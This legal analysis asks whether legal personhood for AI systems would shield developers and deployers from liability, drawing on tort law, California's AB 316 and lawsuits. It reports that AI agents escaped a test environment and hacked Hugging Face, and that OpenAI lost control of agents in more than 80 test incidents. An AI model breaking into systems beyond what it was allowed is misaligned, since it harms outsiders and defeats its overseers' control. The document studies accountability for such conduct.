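# Legal status for AI systems as a liability shield for their developers: proposals and objections

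## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

An AI system owns nothing and cannot be sued, so when one causes harm, the injured party seeks payment from a person or a company. Courts decide who must pay using rules that mostly predate computers. Some of the changes that legislators and legal scholars have proposed would make the AI system itself, or an entity that exists to hold it, owe the damages. If the injured party could claim only from that system or entity, the companies that made or use the system would have a liability shield, which is any rule that protects someone from a claim they would otherwise have to pay.

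Developers and deployers could both gain from a liability shield, but their interests differ. A developer trains and supplies a model, while a deployer puts a model or an agent to use. One firm can be both, as when an AI company runs its own chatbot, but a deployer often pays for access to another company's model. A rule can protect one of them and leave the other fully exposed. Deciding who should pay is hardest for AI agents, systems that act towards a goal without routine human approval of each step, because both companies may be unaware of what the agent is doing when it causes harm.

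### Carelessness, defective products and employees

Most claims for accidental harm fall under tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injury. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, most of it made by judges. Its most general claim is negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a driver who causes a fatal crash by looking at a phone instead of the road. To win, the plaintiff must show that the driver owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. The causal link must also be fairly direct, which typically means that a defendant is liable only for injuries it could reasonably have anticipated.

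An article in Lawfare explains that a company owes this duty, even without a contract, to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so AI developers already face claims from people who never used their models.

Product liability does not formally require proof that anyone was careless. If a new kettle has faulty wiring and burns down a kitchen, the owner need only prove that a commercial seller sold it in a defective condition and that the defect caused the fire. One justification is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than a householder can. The rule is less strict than it sounds. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a leading test for defective design, which weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, is close to a test of whether the maker took reasonable care.

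Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If an employee carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries, the employer owes the cyclist damages even if it trained and supervised the driver well. If the driver had borrowed the van for a weekend trip, the employer would ordinarily owe nothing. An employer is vicariously liable only when an employee has committed a tort, and software cannot commit one under present law because it has no legal duties to breach. Some scholars want courts to treat AI agents as if they were employees. Ramakrishnan objects that courts would then have to ask whether a program behaved reasonably, when the question that matters is whether its developer did.

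### Legal persons and limited liability

A legal person is anything the law lets hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a human being or a company. A legal person can have some of these rights and duties without having others. Kurki (2023) observes in *Legal Personhood* that an infant has rights that other people administer and bears no responsibility for its actions. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?*, a forum post about banning AI personhood, notes that a company can own a warehouse, sign a lease and face a lawsuit, but cannot vote.

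Kurki separates three questions about AI systems: whether the system has assets and obligations distinct from its owner's, whether it can make binding deals that the owner cannot cancel, and whether the law attributes the harm it causes to the system or to the owner. A legislature could settle each question separately, though some combinations would be useless. For example, a system that owed compensation but could not own property would have nothing to pay with. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* takes this separation further and proposes that AI agents bear legal duties even if they have no rights.

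Legal status does not require consciousness. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, argue that societies assign parts of the bundle of rights and responsibilities that makes up personhood to solve practical problems. One of their precedents is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself. If no owner appears to satisfy the claim, a court can seize the ship and sell it. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue instead that the suit is a way to reach property whose owner is absent or unknown, and that it gives the ship no legal standing. The disagreement matters little for who pays, because on either reading the claimant can recover from the ship's value without a court having to consider whether the ship is conscious.

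Alexander and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of legal personhood. The law creates companies and can abolish them, whereas it recognises human beings as persons because of what they are. Arguments about machine minds might bear on the human kind of personhood, but a proposal to have an AI system pay damages needs only the kind that companies have.

Limited liability is a separate rule, although it usually comes with the company form. Under this rule, the owners of an entity can lose what they put into it but do not owe its debts. Suppose two friends each put $50,000 into a company that runs a restaurant, and the food poisons a wedding party. The company owes the guests $1 million. The friends lose their $100,000, but the guests cannot take their houses. (A friend who personally left the chicken out overnight could still be liable, because the rule does not protect owners from liability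 for their own carelessness.) The company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award.

An entity can be a legal person without giving its owners this protection. In most American states, an ordinary partnership can own property and be sued in its own name, but the partners remain liable for its debts. So a statute that only made an AI system a legal person would leave open whether its owner had to cover what the system could not pay.

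### An example: a $40 million loss

A developer trains a model and sells access to it. Another business, the deployer, uses the model to run an AI agent that compares suppliers' prices and places orders, which is a lawful task. While collecting prices, the agent gets into an outside firm's servers and overwrites the systems there. The firm has no contract with the developer or the deployer. Repairs and lost trade cost it $40 million.

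The entity that holds the agent and its accounts has $2 million. That entity might be a small company owned by the deployer or, if the law allowed it, the agent itself. In this example, the developer and the deployer could each pay the whole $40 million, but the outsider can recover the other $38 million only if it can hold someone besides the entity liable.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a similar case from July 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI gained access to the internet during a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had both built and deployed the agents, whereas in the example two companies divide those roles and each can blame the other.

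The outsider could not sue the agent today. Alexander and colleagues report that the law classes AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on their status, and that a person is normally responsible for harm an object causes, as an owner is for a dog's bite. If the entity is a company, the outsider can sue it, but it can pay only five cents on the dollar.

The outsider has a stronger claim against the deployer. The deployer may have given the agent far more access than price comparison required, or ignored earlier signs of trouble, and either could be negligence. Vicarious liability applies to the deployer's human staff, so if an engineer carelessly set the agent's permissions, the deployer is liable for the engineer's carelessness. If the agent is placed in a subsidiary, though, the outsider has to prove that the deployer or its people were careless, because owning the subsidiary is not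 enough to make the deployer liable.

The outsider would argue that the developer trained, tested or released the model carelessly. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The outsider could win such a case, but not easily. Besides showing that the developer tested too little, the outsider must show that proper testing would have prevented this particular damage, which is hard when nobody can trace the system's inner workings. Courts in other fields have often relaxed that burden when the defendant was plainly careless.

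Product liability would spare the outsider some of this, if a model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot was a product. Some appellate courts have said the same of ordinary apps, but the question is open for software in general. Tsalidis (2026), in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, a campaign paper from the Future of Life Institute, reports that developers argue state product liability laws do not apply to them.

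Recovery also depends on the kind of loss. Courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury to the plaintiff's person or property. That reluctance does not extend to trade lost because the plaintiff's own property was damaged. The outsider would therefore argue that the agent caused the lost sales by damaging its property, and the defendants might reply that overwritten data are not property in the relevant sense. The example assumes that the outsider wins this point. If the agent had instead tricked the outsider into wiring $40 million to a stranger, the outsider would, on Ramakrishnan's account, have no claim under existing negligence doctrine, even against a careless developer.

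If both companies were careless, someone has to divide the liability between them. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, listed the sharing of responsibility among the issues that need more clarity, and left it to courts, agencies and legislatures. Claudio Zucca, in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), writes that under current rules a developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its models' defects cause. If that is right, a shield would relieve developers of liability that is already small.

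### Four ways to avoid paying

A developer or deployer facing the outsider's claim could argue that the AI acted alone. In this autonomous-AI defence, the company admits that the agent overwrote the servers but denies liability for the damage. If only the developer succeeds, the deployer owes the $40 million. If both succeed, the outsider can at best recover from the $2 million entity. A California statute bars this defence.

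A legislature could instead make the AI a legal person, which would owe the damages out of its own $2 million. The European Parliament floated this idea for robots in 2017, but the EU has since retreated from it, as Baeyaert describes. Personhood would mainly protect the deployer, or whoever else owns the agent, because the law now tends to attribute the agent's acts to its owner. But the owner is protected only if the law also makes the agent alone liable, which Kurki calls the question of "where the buck stops". A delivery driver, for example, is a legal person, and the employer still pays when the driver causes a crash. The developer would gain less. Its carelessness in training the model is its own tort whatever the agent's status, unless courts come to treat the agent's act as breaking the causal link between the training and the damage.

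Company law already gives the deployer much the same protection without changing the AI system's legal status. The deployer forms a limited-liability company, puts the agent and $2 million into it, and has the company do the trading. If the agent causes $40 million in damage, the company owes the full amount, but the deployer loses only its $2 million, provided it was not careless itself. A draft bill in Delaware would adapt this form to companies that an AI agent manages. The arrangement does not protect an outside developer and may well increase its risk, because the injured party then has a strong reason to sue the developer as the only remaining defendant with money.

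The last device is a safe harbour, a statutory protection from liability for those who meet stated conditions, which might include publishing a safety plan or submitting to an audit. The statute names whom it protects, and Illinois's SB 3444 names the developer. Under such a law, the outsider in the example could not hold liable a developer that had met the conditions, and would have to pursue the deployer and the entity. Safe harbours are an ordinary regulatory tool in policy discussion. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a panel discussion, lists them among six such tools, alongside courts and sector rules. Few commenters to NTIA discussed safe harbours, but some of those who did doubted that companies should have one for harm that their AI systems cause. A number of commenters wanted the protection for researchers who test AI systems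 in good faith.

Public debate often conflates legal personhood for AI systems with safe harbours for the companies that develop them. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* lists shielding AI companies from liability first among the likely effects of personhood, and *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, an online essay, discusses when a model should have enough personhood to shield its developers. Personhood could have that effect if a legislature wrote the law that way, but it is a status of the AI system and adds a defendant, even if that defendant has little money. A company's safe harbour depends on its conduct, and the company can lose it by no longer meeting the conditions. A safe harbour removes a defendant without adding another, and the AI system remains property.

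These devices can also work together. Suppose the developer in the example qualifies for a safe harbour, the deployer keeps the agent in a limited-liability company, and the outsider cannot prove that the deployer itself was careless. The outsider then recovers $2 million and bears the other $38 million, even though the AI is not a legal person.

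## How current law ties an AI system's acts to a company, and the defence that the AI acted alone

In the $40 million example, the outsider must connect the agent's break-in to something the developer or the deployer did, or to a rule that makes one of them liable without proof of carelessness. Negligence, product liability and agency law can each provide that connection, though not equally against both companies. A company that pleads the autonomous-AI defence denies that connection.

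### What a claimant must prove

| Area of law | Against the developer | Against the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It trained, tested or released the model carelessly, and proper care would have prevented this damage | It gave the agent too much access or ignored signs of trouble, and proper care would have prevented this damage |
| Product liability | The model is a product, and a defect in it caused the damage | Usually no claim, unless the deployer also sold the agent |
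| Agency law | Usually no claim, because the agent was not acting for the developer | The agent's act counts as the deployer's own |

The negligence claims would depend on what people did. The outsider's lawyers would ask what the deployer's engineers let the agent do and whether anyone was watching it. An engineer who lets a price-comparison agent read a fixed list of supplier websites has taken more care than one who lets it run code anywhere on the internet. Causation should be fairly easy to prove, because the agent could not have overwritten a server if it had been unable to run code.

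The developer is less directly connected to the damage than the deployer. The outsider might show that the developer never checked how the model behaves when something blocks its task, or that it saw the model break into systems during testing and released it anyway. The developer could answer that it had told customers to restrict the model's access, or that the deployer had switched off a safeguard. Either answer would shift blame toward the deployer, which is one reason to sue both.

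Claims like these need no new statute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee began its analysis of a 2025 bill on AI defences with the state's general rule that people answer for injuries they cause by failing to use "ordinary care or skill in the management of their property or person". An AI system is property, so the rule already covers a company that manages one carelessly.

Product liability applies mainly to the developer, as the seller of the model. The deployer in the example used the model but did not sell it. The outsider bought nothing, but courts let bystanders sue over defective products, as when a car with bad brakes hits a pedestrian.

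Proving a defect is harder. Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, explains in the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* that a court will weigh the alleged defect against what fixing it would do to the product. Fixing an AI agent could make it less useful, because the persistence that gets it past a broken link on a supplier's site may also get it past a login page.

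Claimants often plead several theories at once, in case one fails. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads defective design and failure to warn both as strict product liability and as negligence. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims remain. The complaint also pleads negligent undertaking, which means carelessly doing something that one took on without having a duty to do it.

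*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the definition of agency from the Restatement, a widely used summary of American agency law. Under that definition, one person (the principal) agrees that another person (the agent) may act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Both must be persons, so an "AI agent" is not an agent in this sense. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If a company's software sends out a wrong price, the company is treated as having sent it, just as if it had printed the price on a leaflet.

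In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that courts should go further and treat an AI agent as the legal agent of whoever deploys it. A company is liable for the inaccuracies of writers it hires and must honour contracts that its human agents sign. If companies could escape those duties by using AI, they would have a reason to replace people with it even where it did the work worse.

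Desai and Riedl think applying agency law directly to software is a mistake. Human agents respond to incentives and penalties, whereas engineers can restrict software directly, for instance by limiting the interfaces it uses to reach other systems. They would instead use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They also worry that describing software as a representative of humans helps people who want to argue that it is conscious.

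Schneier's rule might give deployers a new argument. Like the employer whose driver borrowed the van for the weekend, a deployer could claim that breaking into servers was not part of a price-comparison agent's job. A company cannot make this argument about a tool, although the person suing then usually has to prove that the company was careless.

### Three rulings on chatbots and search summaries

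The best-known attempt at something like an autonomous-AI defence came from a deployer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same site, ruled out applications after travel, and it refused to pay.

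British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Schneier describes the airline as arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but those words are the tribunal's summary of what the airline's position implied. Air Canada had said that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and had not explained why. The tribunal called the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity remarkable and rejected it. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and nobody in the case sued the chatbot's developer.

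In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Her core allegation, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) summarises it, was that personalised chatbot content contributed to his decision. In May 2025, the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida mostly refused the defendants' request to dismiss the case.

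The court ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations. The court also let Garcia proceed against Google, which she accused of helping to build its models into the app. A company that supplies the technology may therefore have to defend a product claim even when another company runs the service.

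On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the court never decided whether the app was defective. In July 2025 it refused to let the defendants appeal the ruling early, as George Mason University notes. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury considered the question. At least on this court's reasoning, an agent that overwrites servers should be easier to call a product than a chatbot, because a claim about it would have little to do with expression.

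In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries shown with its search results. By Schneier's account, the court rejected the arguments that users can check the answers and that they know not to trust AI blindly. It called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google is both developer and deployer of this feature, so the court did not need to separate the two roles.

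Schneier calculates that Google publishes about 16,000 faulty summaries every second, assuming that every search produces a summary and that a tenth of them contain mistakes. Most of the errors are harmless, but if the ruling holds, liability on that scale could be ruinous for the feature. Schneier would welcome the pressure to make the summaries more accurate.

All three disputes concerned words that a system produced for its users. A company would be most tempted to argue that the AI acted alone if an agent began a lawful task and then damaged a stranger's property, but none of these disputes involved that situation.

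### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a learning machine does something its maker could neither predict nor control. Blaming the maker seems unfair, and there is nobody else to blame. Courts can order a party that did nothing wrong to pay compensation, as they do with the employer of a careless driver, but the worry about a gap still has some basis in each of the areas of law above.

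A claim can succeed even if the AI system behaved unpredictably. The claimant has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, but usually not the exact way it happened. A zoo that leaves a tiger's cage unlocked can be liable without having known which street the tiger would take. Similarly, a company that knows its agents sometimes ignore restrictions can foresee damage to other people's computers, even if it could not have guessed whose.

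Negligence law leaves a gap when the kind of harm is new. If an AI agent did something that nobody in the field had reason to expect, a negligence claim would fail and the victim would bear the loss. The same can happen with a new chemical whose dangers no test would have revealed, though AI may produce such surprises more often.

A bigger problem for claimants is that it may be impossible to explain why an AI system acted as it did, such as why the agent in the example broke into the outsider's servers. But the outsider's negligence claim is about the company's conduct, for which there is ordinary evidence such as test results and staff messages. An expert could also do something that would be impossible with a human employee, which is to put the model through the same situation hundreds of times, do the same with a better-trained version, and compare how often each one breaks in. The developer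 controls the model, though, so the outsider would probably need a court order to get access to it, and would have to pay for the testing.

Another familiar difficulty is that several companies may be involved. One may supply the model, another may adapt it, and a third may run the agent. In California, a claimant can recover the whole of an economic loss from any careless company that helped cause it, and the companies can then argue among themselves about their shares. Many other states make each defendant pay only its own share, at least in some cases, so the claimant loses the share of any company that cannot pay.

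None of this helps with wrongs that require intent or knowledge. Fraud requires that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. An American public official who sues for defamation has to prove much the same about the speaker. The law does not recognise an AI system as knowing anything, and the people who run it may never have seen the statement. A company could therefore avoid liability for these wrongs by handing the task to an AI system.

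In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts apply objective standards to AI programs instead of looking for the programs' intentions. Courts already use such standards for people in many settings. They can presume that someone intends the foreseeable consequences of their acts, or ask only whether the person took reasonable care. Since a program cannot pay or reform, the standard would in practice apply to the people and companies that design, deploy and use it.

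Defamation is one of Ayres and Balkin's main examples. Courts make public officials who sue for defamation prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, so that people will not be afraid to discuss public affairs. A program cannot be afraid, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. They compare a defamatory output to an injury from a badly designed product and would ask whether the companies in the chain of production had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

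This would close most of the gap, but there are two difficulties. First, companies can be deterred even if programs cannot, so a developer worried about lawsuits might train its model to avoid discussing politicians at all. Second, judges can adapt judge-made rules, but they have less freedom with a statute that requires a defendant to have acted "knowingly", and a legislature would have to change that wording.

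In a 2026 paper featured on Legal Theory Blog (*Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency*), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI systems and the idea that such systems are "mere tools". They want courts to consider how transparent, predictable and closely supervised a system is. Depending on these factors, the right response could be ordinary liability for fault, strict liability, or a ban. For example, an unsupervised agent whose behaviour nobody could predict would be a natural candidate for strict liability.

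Allen and Gamper insist that liability must ultimately fall on a natural or legal person. That rules out charging the software, but a deployer could still put the agent in a company with $2 million, because a company is also a legal person. An outsider harmed by the agent could then go mostly unpaid unless a court disregards the company's separate existence (veil piercing).

### How the defence would work in court

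Even if the outsider proves that the developer tested its model carelessly, the developer could argue that the agent's decision to break in was a superseding cause. This is a later event so unusual that a court treats it, instead of the earlier carelessness, as the legal cause of the harm. For example, a contractor who leaves a trench unfenced is liable to a pedestrian who falls in, but a court may well decide that the contractor is not liable if a murderer pushes someone in.

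Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant that blames a third party's conduct must prove four things: the third party acted after the defendant did, a reasonable person would consider that act highly unusual, the defendant had no reason to expect it, and the harm was different in kind from what could have been expected from the defendant's own carelessness.

The developer would meet the timing requirement, since the agent acted after the training, but it would have trouble with the others. Whether the break-in was highly unusual depends partly on how many similar incidents the industry has seen, and the developer's own test results may show that it had reason to expect one. The last requirement is probably the hardest to meet. If a developer tests a model to find out whether it attacks other people's computers, then damage to other people's computers is the kind of harm to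 expect from careless testing.

Another, more basic objection is that the agent is not a third party. Present law treats it as an object, and the defendant made it. If a dog's owner leaves the gate open, a court will not excuse the owner on the ground that the dog chose to walk out. A natural event such as a freak storm can count as a superseding cause, but a storm arises independently of the defendant, while the agent's behaviour is a product of the developer's training.

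Legal personhood would weaken this objection, because a court could then treat the agent's decision as the independent act of somebody else. The defence could still fail, however. A hotel that does not repair its room locks can be liable when a burglar attacks a guest, even though the burglar chose to commit the crime, because the locks were meant to keep burglars out. Similarly, a developer that was supposed to guard against break-ins by its agents could not use a break-in as its excuse.

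A deployer would have an even weaker case, because the outsider's complaint is about its choice to let the agent act without approval of each step. Saying that the agent acted alone comes close to admitting that nobody was supervising it. The deployer would do better to blame the developer, arguing that it bought the model with no warning that it might break into servers.

### What California's AB 316 bars and what it leaves

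California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted by AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It covers both developers and deployers.

The bill had little opposition, and the Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. The original text, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), applied only to those who had "developed or used" the AI. Legislators later added "modified", which extends the bill to a company that retrains someone else's model for its own purposes. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available, according to a California Legislature floor analysis.

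The bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had chatbots in mind more than agents. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes her on cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had already tried the defence, and calls the ban on it "narrow but targeted".

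The rule is narrow, because a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence and offer evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the comparative fault (share of the blame) of "any other person or entity". The developer in the example could not tell a jury that it owes nothing because the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that no developer had ever seen a model do such a thing on a task like this, and that nobody could have foreseen it.

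The two arguments use much of the same evidence, and a skilled lawyer will try to make the second sound like the first, but they lead to different trials. If autonomy were a complete defence, the case might end once the developer had shown that nobody told the agent to break in. When the issue is foreseeability, the outsider can introduce the developer's test results and past incidents as evidence, and an agent's autonomy can count against a developer that knew its agents were hard to control.

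AB 316 does not fully settle whether a developer can still plead superseding cause. The developer could argue that it is one of the "other" defences the statute preserves. The outsider would reply that treating the agent's own decision as the superseding cause is the banned defence under another name. The outsider's reading seems better, since otherwise the ban would have very little effect. A defendant could still argue that a person, such as a hacker who hijacked the agent, was the superseding cause.

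The part about comparative fault could help a developer by reducing what it owes for pain and suffering. A jury today can assign a share of the fault to a company that runs an AI system, but not to the system itself. In California, that division matters little for the victim's economic loss, because any careless defendant owes the whole amount, but each defendant owes only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering. If an agent injures someone and the jury puts 80 per cent of the fault on a company with no money, the victim cannot collect that share of the pain and suffering damages from the developer. If a legislature made AI systems legal persons, a developer could try to assign part of the fault to the system itself.

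AB 316 also creates no new claim, and a plaintiff must still prove everything required before. Companies can still blame the user. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, describes suits in which a person committed the last act before the harm. They concern a teenager's suicide and a man who killed his mother and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT.

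In another case of this type, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to throw out the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. AB 316 would not bar either argument, even if the case were in California.

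### The Hugging Face suits

Several hundred AI agents broke into Hugging Face over about two and a half days in July 2026. Two plaintiffs, neither of them Hugging Face, have sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Its complaint, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge business practices that are unfair or that break another law. Here the other law is the state's computer-crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer, or causes it to be accessed, without permission. LASST pre-emptively cites AB 316 and argues that OpenAI is responsible because it developed and deployed the agents.

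This suit tests the gap over intent because it uses the word "knowingly". Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST makes two allegations about knowledge, one of which is that the agents themselves knowingly accessed Hugging Face. To accept this, a court would have to decide that a program can know something in the legal sense and that its knowledge counts as OpenAI's. That would be a large step, because the law treats the software as an instrument.

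LASST's other, more conventional allegation is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (deliberately avoiding finding out). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* puts this claim at the centre of the suit. AB 316 may stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, rather than the company, caused the access. But it does not prove that anybody at OpenAI knew, and OpenAI could deny knowledge without arguing that the agents acted autonomously.

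LASST also calls OpenAI's practices unfair, whether or not they broke the computer-crime law. According to Lotz, LASST argues that OpenAI leaves other people to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. LASST wants an injunction barring the company from accessing computers without authorisation, either itself or through its agents.

A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must show that it was itself injured. LASST alleges that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public about the break-in, according to the complaint as quoted by Bot Mutiny. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against an insurer. Even so, AB 316 leaves OpenAI free to argue that LASST chose to do this work and that the break-in did not cause the expense.

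California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue even if the state itself has not been injured. His suit of 16 November, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, also uses the Unfair Competition Law and adds a public nuisance claim. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that a public nuisance interferes with rights a community shares. Classic cases include blocked roads and polluted rivers, but in 2017 a California appeals court applied the idea to companies that had promoted lead paint knowing it was dangerous.

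Bonta's lawyers seem to have prepared for the argument that the AI acted alone. They dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and call the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, they allege, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. They also allege that the models "do not behave predictably", which is consistent with the attack being foreseeable. A company that knows its agents are unpredictable and capable of cyberattacks can foresee a cyberattack without being able to say when it will happen or who the target will be. This is the best answer to the responsibility gap in the case, although Bonta still has to prove what OpenAI knew.

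Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, and this part of the state's case does not depend on the agents' conduct. According to Xinhua, the complaint says that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the company made misleading statements, its own people made them, so it could not defend itself by arguing that the AI acted alone.

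The state is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices and for up to three kinds of payment. Xinhua lists a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of money OpenAI improperly obtained, and the surrender of profits from the practices. The outsider in the example would instead want damages to cover the cost of repairs and lost trade.

OpenAI publicly disputes both suits. Its spokesperson called LASST's suit "completely without merit", a position that *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes spokesperson Drew Pusateri's response to the state's suit, that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has worked to understand and address it. Pusateri added that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over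 a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

None of these replies is an autonomous-AI defence. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to mention any court filing in which OpenAI answers either complaint, so there is no basis for saying the company relies on such a defence. Pusateri's point about other labs could make that defence harder, since it is difficult to call a problem unforeseeable when every major developer has identified it.

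Because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, neither suit will show how a court would divide liability between a developer and a separate deployer. Nor is either suit an ordinary negligence claim by the victim of a break-in. The nuisance claim could lead to a ruling on whether an agent's decision breaks the chain of causation. Otherwise, courts may not decide that question until someone in the outsider's position sues for damages.

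## Proposals to make the AI system itself a legal person

A legislature could let the outsider in the $40 million example sue the agent itself by making the agent a legal person. It could do this before any court rules on whether the agent's decision breaks the chain of causation. The agent would then need assets to pay damages, and the legislature would have to decide whether the companies behind the agent still owe what it cannot pay.

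### What a personhood statute would contain

The statute would need a register so that claimants could find out which system to sue. Registering an AI system is harder than registering a company, because a model is a set of files that can run in thousands of copies at once, each working for a different customer. If the register listed the model, all the copies would share the same assets, and a single $40 million break-in could leave nothing for people harmed by other copies. If it listed each running copy, a deployer could start a new, debt-free copy as soon as the old one was in debt. The most workable unit is probably the agent together with its accounts and permissions, for as long as one business runs it. Alexander and colleagues, who take AI personhood seriously, would consider it only for future systems that are "suitably individuated".

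A registered agent also needs property that a court can seize. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) cites Hadfield and Koh's point that agents would have to hold assets in their own name and under their own control. Insurance could replace most of those assets. A policy in the agent's name would pay claims up to a limit, and the premiums would come from the agent's earnings or from its owner.

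If a statute made an AI agent a legal person, someone would still have to receive court papers, instruct lawyers and decide whether to settle on its behalf. The statute would also have to specify whether the agent is liable for all the damage it causes or only for damage that a reasonable agent would have avoided. In the second case, courts would have to judge whether a program behaved reasonably, which Ramakrishnan thinks is the wrong question.

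### Who pays the $40 million under each rule

The developer and the deployer are protected only if a separate rule frees them from liability alongside the agent, which none of these provisions does. Suppose the agent has its $2 million and no insurance, and the statute makes it liable for the whole loss. The table shows what the outsider recovers, assuming that any liable company owes the full amount and can pay it.

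| Rule for the companies | Outsider proves only the developer careless | Outsider proves only the deployer careless | Outsider proves neither careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute releases both | $2m | $2m | $2m |
| The statute releases only the deployer | $40m | $2m | $2m |
| The statute releases only the developer | $2m | $40m | $2m |
| Each company answers for its own carelessness | $40m | $40m | $2m |
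| Both companies are jointly liable for whatever the agent owes | $40m | $40m | $40m |

The agent is a legal person in every row, so the outsider can infer very little from personhood alone. If the statute releases both companies, the outsider bears $38 million of the loss even when it can prove both were careless. If each company answers for its own carelessness, the outsider keeps every negligence claim it has today and gains a defendant with $2 million. Joint liability would leave the companies worse off than they are now, because they would owe $40 million even if they had done nothing wrong.

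A deployer could end up in that position even if the statute didn't mention joint liability. An agent with its own legal duties could commit a tort, which today's software cannot, and a court might then hold the deployer vicariously liable as the agent's employer. The developer would be better placed if the statute left the point open, because it could argue that the break-in was the independent act of another person. A company that wanted to use personhood as a shield would therefore need the legislature to write its release from liability into the statute.

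Roman law had a rule of this kind for slaves, who were not legal persons but could trade with a fund called a *peculium*. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that a master who had ordered a transaction owed the creditor the full amount. If the transaction merely related to the slave's management of the fund, the master owed no more than the fund was worth. Nobody ordered the agent to break into the outsider's servers, so a modern copy of this rule would limit the deployer's liability to $2 million. But the Roman creditors had chosen to deal with the slave and could ask about the fund first, whereas the outsider had no dealings with the agent until its own servers stopped working.

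### Solum's trustee and the European Parliament's electronic persons

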